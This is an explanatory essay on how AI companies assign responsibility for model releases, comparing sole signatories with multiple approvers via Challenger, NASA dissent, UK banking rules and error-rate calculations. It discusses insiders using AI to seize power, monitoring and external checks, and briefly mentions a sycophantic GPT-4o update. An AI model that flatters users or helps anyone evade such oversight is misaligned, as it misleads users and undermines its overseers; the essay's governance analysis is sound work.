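After a decade of experience with the regime, the British authorities are trimming it but keeping senior leaders accountable. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) jointly announced the first changes in April 2026, and the FCA said they would maintain the principle of senior leaders' accountability (FCA, 2026). In October the two regulators proposed ending the annual certification of less senior staff and letting firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of seeking prior approval. They would still require prior approval for chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, and the PRA expects about 43% fewer applications, according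 to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

The regulators also want to abolish two categories of senior manager at firms that only the Financial Conduct Authority regulates, because firms had used them as catch-alls and named too many people. The regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). An AI company that named a responsible person for every filter and prompt would probably have the same problem and end up with a long list of names that nobody consults.

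### Whether answerable people decide better

Lerner and Tetlock's review of the experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people who expect to answer for a decision sometimes think harder about it and sometimes only prepare a better defence, depending on the circumstances.

Accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. The audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people decided than with the result, and entitled to ask. People who knew the audience's views tended to move towards them, and those who had already committed themselves tended to look for justifications. Careful thinking did not always help. Accountable people sometimes tried to use all the information they had and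 so gave weight to irrelevant details.

The safety officer's position is close to the bad case. She knows the chief executive wants to launch on Monday. People question her approvals only when something goes wrong, and then they judge her by the result. An outside reviewer could change this with little effort by picking three of her decisions at random every quarter, including ones that turned out well, and asking how she weighed the evidence. She would have to be ready to explain any of her decisions without knowing what the reviewer hoped to hear.

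Many of the experiments took place in laboratories with little at stake, so they are only a rough guide to how an executive behaves when a product launch is at risk. They still give a reason to doubt that more accountability always means better decisions.

Another group of experiments, reported by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman in 2012, seemed to show that people were more truthful if they signed a declaration of honesty before filling in a form than if they signed at the end. In the best-known experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the end. The researchers took this to be more honest, since higher mileage can mean a higher premium.

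In 2020 the same researchers, with two colleagues, published six new experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total and found no benefit from signing first. The blog Data Colada then found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

Even if the finding had been true, it was about when people sign, and would not have shown that people who sign are more careful than people who don't. A company therefore has no good reason to expect much from the act of signing, and should pay more attention to who will question the signatory afterwards.

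### Companies and people in AI law

The main AI laws put their duties on companies. Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance that will ensure staff carry it out. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from the developer of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require any officer to sign for a model.

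The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes slightly further. Companies that adopt it promise to decide who in their organisation oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance. The code's examples include the head of research and the chief risk officer. This resembles the British banks' map of responsibilities, but no regulator approves the people responsible or can fine them personally. Fines under the AI Act fall on the model's provider and can reach 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

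OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also makes two of the group's companies responsible for compliance without naming an individual. It is more specific about who may revise the framework than about who answers for a release under it. The head of safety systems, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes, and the legal department is in charge of the process.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to describe how that officer had verified compliance, including what materials they had reviewed. An earlier draft would have put the signatory at risk of prosecution for perjury, but the legislature removed that provision before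 passing the bill.

The required description was the most useful part, because an officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so or lie to the attorney general. But the annual statement would have covered the company's compliance over the year, without requiring the officer to approve each update.

There are good reasons to hold the company liable. Bovens points out that a court then does not have to work out which employees caused the harm. According to Thompson, supporters also argue that the organisation is best able to compensate victims and carry out reforms. Thompson agrees that organisations should face penalties, but he objects to penalising only organisations, because individuals are still the ones who act and who have to carry out any reforms. A fine that shareholders pay three years later may do little to deter an executive who collects a bonus for launching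 on time.

### Blame without control

Naming a person can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. In her cases, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses cases including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected.

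A sole signatory could easily end up in the same position. The safety officer sees only a summary that leaves out the insulin. If she refuses to sign, the chief executive may replace her with someone more willing. If she signs and a user dies, the company can truthfully say that she approved the update. It might then replace her and keep the procedure that misled her.

A signatory with real power to refuse is not a crumple zone, meaning someone blamed for a failure she had little control over. An operator who has seconds to take over from an autopilot has very little choice, whereas the safety officer can leave the form unsigned, and the current model stays in place. But her power has to be more than formal. If she has signed sixty updates in a row without postponing one, and the chief executive can fire her at will, there is good reason to doubt that she can refuse.

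The power to refuse an update also doesn't give the signatory the information needed to judge it. Thompson treats compulsion and ignorance as separate excuses, so removing one leaves the other. A safety officer who can reject any update but never sees the testers' notes will reject the wrong ones. She deserves blame if she could have asked for the notes and didn't, but much less if the product team kept them from her.

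Any penalty should depend on what the signatory did rather than on how much harm followed. If she signs two updates without reading the evidence, and one is harmless while the other hurts thousands of people, she has been equally careless both times. Thompson notes that the harm in the worst disasters exceeds what the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even together. No fine or dismissal would be proportionate to a release of weights that helped someone make a biological weapon, so the company has to remain liable as well.

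When the sole signatory is the chief executive, he can hardly complain that he had no power to refuse, because he controls the budget, the schedule and the staff who write the evidence. The danger is instead that few people above him can question or punish him. His signature therefore makes him answerable only to the extent that the board, the courts or a regulator is willing to ask how he made the decision and able to act if the answer is bad.

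## What one signature leaves out, and how the gaps can be filled

A sole signatory may never hear an important objection. She may have her own reasons to want a launch, she may be away or overworked, and she may use her authority for her own benefit. A company can address most of these problems while still letting her approve ordinary releases alone.

### How the objections to the Challenger launch got lost

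The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas leaked through a booster rocket joint sealed with rubber O-rings. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, had advised against launching because cold rubber might seal too slowly.

NASA approved launches in stages. Contractors certified their parts in writing to project managers, who answered to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator, was above him and chaired the final review.

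Thiokol's engineers made their case in a telephone conference that began at about 8:45 p.m. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

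Kilminster asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, again argued against the launch. Boisjoly later testified that a senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Kilminster came back on the line to recommend launching.

NASA wanted Thiokol's recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald directed the motor project and was representing Thiokol in Florida. In *Notes from January 27, 1986*, he wrote that he told Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, that he "would not sign the letter". Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents. Whichever account is right, NASA received a recommendation that had one name on it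 and didn't mention the disagreement within Thiokol.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened to each objection:

| Objection | Who heard it at NASA | Did Aldrich or Moore hear it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's first recommendation, to wait for 53°F | Mulloy, his superior Stanley Reinartz, Hardy and others on the call | No |
| The engineers' continued opposition during the break | Nobody, because Thiokol had muted the line | No |
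| McDonald's further protest about the O-rings | Mulloy and Reinartz | No |
| Rough seas that threatened recovery of the boosters | Mulloy and Reinartz | Yes, Aldrich did |
| Ice on the launch pad | Several managers | Yes, but without a clear understanding of one contractor's view that it made launching unsafe |

Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich late that night about the recovery ships and did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take it higher, although his deputy had suggested telling Aldrich. McDonald was waiting at the fax machine for part of that call and assumed they had discussed the O-rings.

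At about five in the morning they told William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall centre, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it, and showed him Kilminster's fax. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain, but he spoke to Moore and Aldrich before the flight and didn't mention the concern. When the Commission asked why, he cited the signed fax.

Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said NASA would not have launched if they had known, and the Commission thought a launch would have been highly unlikely. People naturally say such things after a disaster, but managers had postponed the same flight a day earlier because of crosswinds, so they were evidently willing to delay for a reason they knew about.

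McDonald's refusal therefore affected only who signed the recommendation. His spoken comments had also been easy to misread. Before the break he pointed out that the cold would affect the backup O-ring less than the main one, and Hardy took this as support for launching. McDonald told the Commission that he had not meant it that way, but also that he had never said he opposed the launch. When Reinartz asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered. Boisjoly had already concluded that there was no point in arguing further.

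### Two officials who wrote "no-go"

In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery on mission STS‑121. Three years earlier a piece of insulating foam had fallen from a fuel tank during launch and fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. NASA had since removed the worst sources of loose foam, but not the ice-frost ramps, lumps of foam that covered metal brackets on the tank. A new ramp design had done worse than the old one in a wind tunnel.

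Senior managers had to sign a certificate printed with the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that O'Connor and Scolese crossed out those words and wrote that they were "no go" because NASA might lose the shuttle to foam damage. Both added that they would not appeal against the decision to fly. If foam damaged Discovery, its crew could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue.

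NASA's engineers had rated the foam "probable/catastrophic", meaning it would probably destroy a shuttle if the agency flew about 100 missions with the old design. Discovery was the first shuttle to fly with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category (Harwood, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). O'Connor thought the foam was only just in that category. He voted no partly to make sure that NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, made the decision himself (Los Angeles Times, *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*). The programme manager, Wayne Hale, had helped give the foam its rating mainly for the same reason (*Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline*).

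Griffin sat through the review, heard the arguments and formally accepted the risk. He disagreed with the rating and thought the crew faced no direct threat. He also wanted to finish building the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and said he would end the programme if it had another major accident.

Discovery flew in July and came back safely, which is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. If "probable" meant a 50% chance of disaster over 100 flights, the risk on each flight was about 0.7%, so Discovery was very likely to return safely even if O'Connor and Scolese had judged the danger perfectly.

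Their dissent did not stop the flight, but it ensured that the person who accepted the risk knew about it and had to give reasons. Writing it down also made the disagreement more exact. The two notes show that the case for flying depended on the space station as a refuge, so a mission that could not reach the station would have needed a different justification. The notes also raise a question about the rescue, because the second shuttle would have had the same foam, and O'Connor admitted that launching it would have been a tough call.

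The two cases differ in the dissenters' standing as well as in the paperwork. O'Connor and Scolese were senior officials with their own places on the certificate and direct access to the administrator. Boisjoly worked for a contractor, several levels below anyone who could stop the launch. His case is the more useful comparison for an AI company, where a tester may find a problem in an update that their manager wants to ship.

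The smallest measure that would help the tester is a right to send a written objection to the signatory without going through her manager, and to get a written answer before release. If the tester writes that the April version encourages people to stop taking insulin, the safety officer can still approve it, but she must first explain why she thinks the tester is wrong, and she can't later say that nobody told her.

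Such a rule could produce too many objections. If objecting has no downside, cautious employees may do it every time to protect themselves, and a signatory who receives twenty notes will skim them all. The company can reduce this by asking each objector to name the harm they expect and the test result that would change their mind. Boisjoly might have struggled with the second request. When NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, though he knew that cold made things worse. The signatory should therefore accept an honest "I don't have the data" as an answer, and ask whether the objector could get it in a few days.

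Objecting may also damage a career. According to WGCU News (2021), Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the Commission about the engineers' advice. McDonald said he had not been demoted, and that the company "just took my people away and gave me a more menial job" (Los Angeles Times, *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*). William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, thought McDonald and Boisjoly deserved promotion.

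Anthropic has some rules that could help. It promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also shares the unredacted version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so a tester has a fair chance of noticing if her finding is missing. But a manager can punish someone without breaking either rule, for example by giving her duller work.

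### A chief executive who answers for both revenue and safety

Like Lund, a chief executive has to judge both as an engineer and as a manager. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". They could have done this without being dishonest, because the data on O-rings and temperature were ambiguous, and managers who wanted to please NASA could read them as reassuring.

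A chief executive who approves AI models has a financial reason to read uncertain test results favorably at nearly every launch. Suppose tests suggest that a model gives bad medical advice in 1% to 3% of conversations, the company's limit is 2%, and launching on Monday would bring in a large contract. He can honestly believe that the true rate is under the limit, as most people in his place would. Having a safety officer sign instead helps only if he doesn't control her job or budget.

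The least intrusive remedy is to have someone with no stake in the launch read the evidence before release and write to the board. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the company's 2024 policy, criticized the procedure for major decisions as little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding, and called for strong external auditing. Anthropic has since banned financial interests for external reviewers of its Risk Reports and for their superiors, and a similar ban applies to close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers can publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential information.

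About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside firm to check whether it followed its own procedures. That review would reveal a skipped step, but the policy explicitly excludes the substance of decisions from it, so an officer who followed every step but badly misjudged a risk would pass.

Another outside check is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The assessors OpenAI admitted in November are the first result of that pledge. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI cover what its team may see and publish, so it can influence a release but not control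 it.

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but in Illinois, SB 315 legally requires audits of the developers it covers.

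| Check | Power over a release | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | They examine and report | Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The accord's external auditor | Reports | A voluntary agreement |
| The accord's board committee | Can block only if the company's own rules let it | A voluntary agreement and those rules |
| Audits under SB 315 | Auditors report | State law |
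| Anthropic's external reviewers | They report, usually in public | Company policy |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, when comparison with rivals plays a major role | Can withhold approval of the Risk Report | Company policy |

Most of these people can therefore only report, and a report changes a launch only if it arrives in time and someone with power acts on it. An audit mostly examines what a company has already done, so it is more likely to improve the next release than to stop the current one. SB 315 makes audits a legal requirement, which matters if a company would rather not have one, but it does not make the auditor a second signatory.

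A board committee is the part of the accord most likely to stop a launch, because directors can already give orders to a chief executive. But its members need to be free of the same conflict of interest, since a director who holds shares or represents an investor also gains from a launch.

There are good reasons not to give outsiders a veto. An evaluator loses nothing from the delay if she blocks a sound update, but she will be blamed if she approves a harmful one, so she has reason to refuse whenever she is unsure. She may also know less about the model than the people who trained it. If she depends on the company for access or income, a veto will also make the company choose its evaluators more carefully, and it may choose them for the wrong qualities.

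A short hold is a reasonable compromise. The invented company could let an outside evaluator delay a release once, for ten days, by sending the board a written reason. The directors could lift the hold early or intervene before it ended. If they did nothing, the signatory's approval would take effect on the eleventh day. She would still be responsible for the decision, but nobody could rush the release through before the board had time to consider it. Ten days is a long delay for a company that updates its model every month, so the hold should apply only to new models and to releases that the company can't reverse.

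### When the signatory is away or has too much to read

McDonald and Kilminster took turns representing Thiokol at launches. This was a sensible way to cover for each other, but it gave the company two people who could plausibly speak for it. When McDonald, who was in Florida, refused to sign off on a launch, Kilminster signed from Utah.

A deputy creates the same opening, even one whose approvals soon lapse. When the safety officer refuses a version, the head of product can take it to the deputy with a slightly better summary. The company should therefore attach her refusal to the version. The deputy could still approve a changed version, or the same one on new evidence, but he would first see her reasons and would have to record what had changed.

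Too much work is a more common problem than absence. If a serious update takes ten hours to review and the safety officer has forty hours a month, she can review four. If five arrive each month, the backlog will reach six after half a year, and a new update will wait about six weeks. She will probably start spending eight hours on each, then six, and nobody will notice until she misses something.

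A company has to decide what happens to an update she hasn't reached. Some companies might release it if she hasn't objected within ten days. In the example, one update in five, or twelve a year, would then go out unread. If an update can't go out without her signature, those twelve wait, and the product team complains until the company hires a second reviewer.

Shuttle launches were supposed to work on the second principle. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that its motors were ready to fly. That evening his team found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and it couldn't. The team's charts arrived by fax in pieces, some after the discussion had started, and the managers decided in half an hour, late at night. Under a default of no release, uncertain data and a late hour are both reasons to wait, and the people who want to launch have to produce the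 missing evidence.

Urgent repairs can't wait, so a default of no release needs an exception for tightening a safeguard or restoring an approved earlier version, as long as someone reviews the change afterwards. The exception must be narrow, because a product team could describe almost any update as a fix.

A time limit helps with ordinary delay. The safety officer could have five working days to approve the update, refuse it or ask a specific question. If she does none of these, the update stays unreleased and the board receives a notice. She might approve a doubtful update on the fifth day to avoid that notice, so the board should also receive one if she is sent more updates than she has time to read. Otherwise the company will blame her for a lack of time that she did not cause.

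### A signatory who misuses the power

The measures so far assume that the signatory wants to do her job properly, but a person who controls a very capable AI system might have other aims. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such systems could let one person or a small group seize power in a country.

They argue that someone who wants to take over a state has usually needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, and could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do that work, he would need far fewer people. The danger grows if the systems are loyal to a particular leader, openly or in secret, or if a few people have access to abilities that nobody else can match. The head of an AI company or a head of state could be well placed to gain all of these advantages.

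This forecast about future systems rests on reasoning about what they could do, not on past cases. Armies and governments might be slow to rely on AI, and rival companies might have equally capable models. But single-signatory approval has a weakness besides the risk of mistakes. If one person approves what a model may do inside the company and who may use it without the normal restrictions, he can also approve exceptions for himself.

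To address the same problem, Anthropic recommends that once AI can fully automate research or greatly speed it up, developers across the industry should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring that limit everyone's ability to bypass it, "up to and including the company's CEO".

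Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard by itself. But it plans to use AI to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by people as well as models, and for training that departs from the constitution, the published document that describes how its models should behave. Logs would deter a chief executive only if he could not delete them and the people who read them could report problems to the board.

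A company can keep one signatory for ordinary releases and still require two approvals for any exception that benefits the signatory personally, any unrestricted access to the most capable models, and any change to the monitoring of senior staff. The second approver must not owe their job to the first, or they may approve whatever the first wants.

The usual reply is that more controllers lead to leaks and stalled decisions. If each person with full access to a model independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking it or having it stolen from them, the yearly risk of a leak or theft is about 2% with two people and 18% with twenty. A stolen model could give someone much worse than the chief executive the same dangerous abilities.

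However, a person can approve access without having it. The second approver needs to know who is asking, for what purpose and under what monitoring, but doesn't need a copy of the model. Similarly, Anthropic's 200 employees can read a full Risk Report without being able to take the weights. The second approver could still leak information about the decision, which may embarrass the company or help a rival, but does less damage than leaking the weights.

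The risk of paralysis is harder to answer, because two people who distrust each other could block urgent work, such as giving a security team unrestricted use of a model during an attack. The company can limit the harm by requiring both people's approval only to extend access, and letting either of them withdraw access or stop a system alone. It could also prepare emergency permissions that expire after a day. Some urgent work would still have to wait until the second person was available, but that delay seems acceptable for the small number of decisions that could give one person lasting power over many others.

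## When additional signatures reduce error

A second approver makes it harder for one person to abuse a powerful model, but less obviously prevents honest mistakes. Outsiders don't know how often reviewers at AI laboratories err, or how often two reviewers make the same error, so the error rates and costs in the calculations below are illustrative.

### Two reviewers and three

Suppose the safety officer misses 10% of harmful updates and wrongly blocks 5% of sound ones. Suppose also that the head of product and the head of security have the same error rates, and that all three make their errors independently.

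If she and the head of product must both approve, a harmful update gets out only when both miss it, which happens 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%, down from 10% when she approves alone. But a sound update also needs both approvals, and it gets them 95% of 95% of the time, or 90.25%. The company therefore blocks 9.75% of its sound updates, up from 5%.

If any two of the three signatures are enough, a harmful update is released when at least two people miss the fault. Exactly two people miss it 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, because there are three possible pairs), and all three miss it 0.1% of the time, for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation gives a 0.725% chance that a sound update is wrongly blocked.

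The table applies five rules to 1,000 updates, of which 50 are harmful.

| Approvals required | Missed faults | Wrongful blocks | Harmful updates released, of 50 | Sound updates blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 5% | 5 | 48 |
| Either of two | 19% | 0.25% | 9.5 | 2 |
| Two of two | 1% | 9.75% | 0.5 | 93 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.725% | 1.4 | 7 |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.05 | 135 |

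Requiring approval from two of three signatories reduces both kinds of error compared with the safety officer deciding alone. It takes more people's time, but the company can save most of the third person's by asking them only when the first two disagree, which happens with about one update in ten.

For a two-of-three rule to reduce error, the reviewers must also usually be right. If each reviewer misses a subtle fault 60% of the time, at least two of the three will miss it 65% of the time, and the company would be slightly better off with one reviewer. Requiring two reviewers to both approve would still help, since they would both miss the fault only 36% of the time.

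The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines the same trade-off in companies that choose between investments and whose managers sometimes misjudge a project. It compares a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if two managers both accept it, with a polyarchy, where either manager can accept it alone. If each manager independently accepts a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*), which is higher unless *p* is 0 or 1. The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects but accepts fewer bad ones.

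A polyarchy suits a company whose proposals are mostly good and whose failures do little damage, while a hierarchy suits one whose bad proposals are common or ruinous. Sah and Stiglitz also found that managers in a hierarchy should each be less strict than managers in a polyarchy, because a project has to get past both of them. A signatory can therefore reasonably be a little less strict when a colleague also has to sign, but she risks relaxing too much.

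Although a polyarchy is a risky way to release a model, it works well for triggering a precaution. Anthropic has such a rule for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. A review can become compulsory if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the public version omits too much. The natural reading is that any one of the four is enough. If they judged independently and each had a 30% chance of overlooking an excessive cut, all four would overlook it less than 1% of the time.

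### What each error costs

In the example, requiring a second signature prevents about 4.5 harmful releases per 1,000 updates and adds about 45 wrongful blocks. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the second signature is worthwhile if a harmful release does more than about ten times as much damage as a wrongful block.

The general formula multiplies two ratios. The first is the number of sound updates per harmful one, here 950/50, or 19. The second is the rise in the wrongful-block rate divided by the fall in the missed-fault rate, here 4.75 percentage points divided by 9. Their product is 10.03.

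Whether a second signature is worth having depends on how much more harm a bad release would do than a wrongly blocked update. If the safety officer wrongly blocks a small change of tone, users get a slightly duller chatbot for another month. If she lets a bad version through, the company may restore the old one the next day. The bad release might do only three times as much harm as the block, which is not enough to justify a second signature. The difference in harm is easily large enough if an update could encourage people to stop taking insulin, or if the company is releasing weights that it can never take back.

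For an urgent repair, the costs can even run the other way, because a wrongful block leaves the harm in place.

The break-even point also depends heavily on how often updates are harmful. If 1% are harmful, a second signature is worthwhile only when a harmful release does at least about 52 times as much damage as a wrongful block. If 20% are harmful, that figure falls to about twice as much. A company that keeps records of past faults can therefore reserve second signatures for the kinds of update that most often go wrong, such as those that connect a model to new tools.

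These calculations treat each decision as final, but product teams usually resubmit blocked updates. A wrongful block therefore does less harm, because a sound update will probably get through on the next attempt, but a harmful update also gets more chances. If the team submits the same faulty version three times and the safety officer judges it afresh each time, there is a 27% chance that she will approve it at least once. With two independent signatories, the chance that both approve it on the same attempt is only about 3% over the three attempts. A sole signatory can get some of that protection by refusing to review a blocked version again until the team shows her what it has changed.

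### When reviewers make the same mistake

The 1% figure depends on the two reviewers' mistakes being unrelated. Engineers who study accidents have long distrusted this assumption, because two people in the same control room tend to misread the same dial.

Swain and Guttmann (1983) gave a simple way to allow for it in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which they wrote for the US nuclear industry. If a person normally misses something with probability *N*, and a colleague has just missed it, the person's own chance of missing it rises to:

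- (1 + 19*N*)/20 under low dependence
- (1 + 6*N*)/7 under moderate dependence
- (1 + *N*)/2 under high dependence

The last formula is equivalent to assuming that the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake half the time and reviews independently the other half. Under moderate dependence, the second reviewer repeats the mistake one time in seven, and under low dependence, one time in twenty.

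The table applies these formulas to reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful updates. The break-even column assumes that 5% of updates are harmful and that joint approval still blocks 9.75% of sound ones.

| Dependence | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss | A harmful release must cost this many wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.45% | 11 |
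| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% | 12 |
| High | 55% | 5.5% | 20 |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | The second signature never pays |

Low and moderate dependence do surprisingly little damage. High dependence takes away half the benefit.

If the reviewers' false alarms are also highly dependent, joint approval would wrongly block about 7.4% of sound updates instead of 9.75%, and the break-even ratio would return to ten. The second signature would then do half as much good and half as much harm as it would if the reviewers erred independently, but it would take just as much of the second reviewer's time.

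Swain and Guttmann relied largely on judgement in choosing these levels, so a company can use the formulas to reason about dependence but not to measure its own. They thought people were more likely to share a mistake if they worked close together, had similar training and did related tasks. They estimated that someone checking another person's routine work against written instructions has about a 10% chance of missing an error.

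Dependence between two executives at an AI company could easily be high. They read the same summary of the same tests, often in the same meeting, and each knows the other is inclined to launch. Before the GPT‑4o update, a second signatory would have had little new information, since the package contained no test for sycophancy.

Additional signatures also cannot reduce errors caused by missing evidence. Suppose that 5 in every 100 harmful updates have a fault that appears nowhere in the package. A single reader misses those five and another five through oversight, for an error rate of 10%. Adding a second reader removes almost all the errors from oversight, because two readers rarely overlook the same thing, but any number of readers would still miss the five hidden faults.

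Anthropic's 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy contains a mild example (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Scores from such tests can lead everyone who reads them to underestimate the model. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and its internal report disclosed the gaps, so an attentive reader could have allowed for them.

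Automated evidence can mislead two people as easily as one. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem the aid failed to report, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid that other instruments contradicted. Two signatories who both rely on an AI system's summary are in a similar position.

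A company can make shared mistakes less likely by giving its reviewers different evidence. The safety officer could read the reports while the head of security spends three hours talking to the model and reading raw conversations. Each would write down a verdict before hearing the other's. The head of security might miss problems that show up only in the reports' statistics, but he could notice that the model agrees with everything he tells it.

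OpenAI applies this reasoning to its safeguards. It combines sealed test environments, monitoring and the model's own training, so that if one fails, another can limit the harm. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on the sealed environments alone. Monitoring works differently from a sealed environment, so it need not have the same faults. Two executives who read the same summary are more likely to miss the same problem.

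### When each reader does less

So far we have assumed that each reviewer works as hard as a sole signatory would. In practice, either may skim because the other has already checked the update or will check it later.

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) measured this kind of slackening in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* by asking students to shout and clap as loudly as they could. Pairs made only 71% of the noise that the same people would have made separately, and groups of six made 40%. Some of that loss came from poor coordination. To isolate the part caused by reduced effort, the researchers blindfolded students, gave them headphones, and had them shout alone while believing that others were shouting too. They shouted at 82% of their solo volume when they thought they had one companion, and at 74% when they thought they had five.

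Reviewing safety reports is very different from shouting, and executives have more at stake than students in an experiment. But *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) pooled 78 studies and found a moderate loss of effort across many kinds of task. The loss shrank or disappeared when others could evaluate each person's contribution, or when people thought the task mattered.

Joint approval can reduce error even if each reviewer is less careful than a sole signatory. If two independent reviewers each miss a share *m* of harmful updates, together they miss *m*². This exceeds the sole signatory's 10% only when *m* is above about 32%, so each reviewer could miss about three times as many harmful updates as the sole signatory before the pair did worse. If the reviewers' errors are highly dependent, the limit is only about 17%. Two executives who share a summary and each read it a little less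 carefully could therefore let through more harmful updates than the safety officer would alone, and they would also block more sound ones.

The company could instead give the safety officer the hours that a second reader would have used. If doubling her time cut the share of faults she misses from 10% to 5%, she would do slightly better than two highly dependent readers, who miss 5.5%, but much worse than two independent ones.

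A company could measure how often its signatories miss faults, and how often they miss the same ones, by planting 40 known faults in test packages over a year. If two signatories each miss four faults and their mistakes are unrelated, they will usually have none or one of those faults in common. If they have three in common, they are largely duplicating each other's work. The company should keep the test packages out of its release system and not tell the signatories which packages contain planted faults.

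OpenAI suggests a similar test for people who supervise AI agents. Its framework gives examples of evidence for a safeguard, including studies showing that users with the right expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. The same standard would suit the people who approve releases, since they also need to understand a warning for it to be useful.

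### What second checks have done in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on second checks, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before one gives it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

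*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021) covered both kinds at an Australian children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

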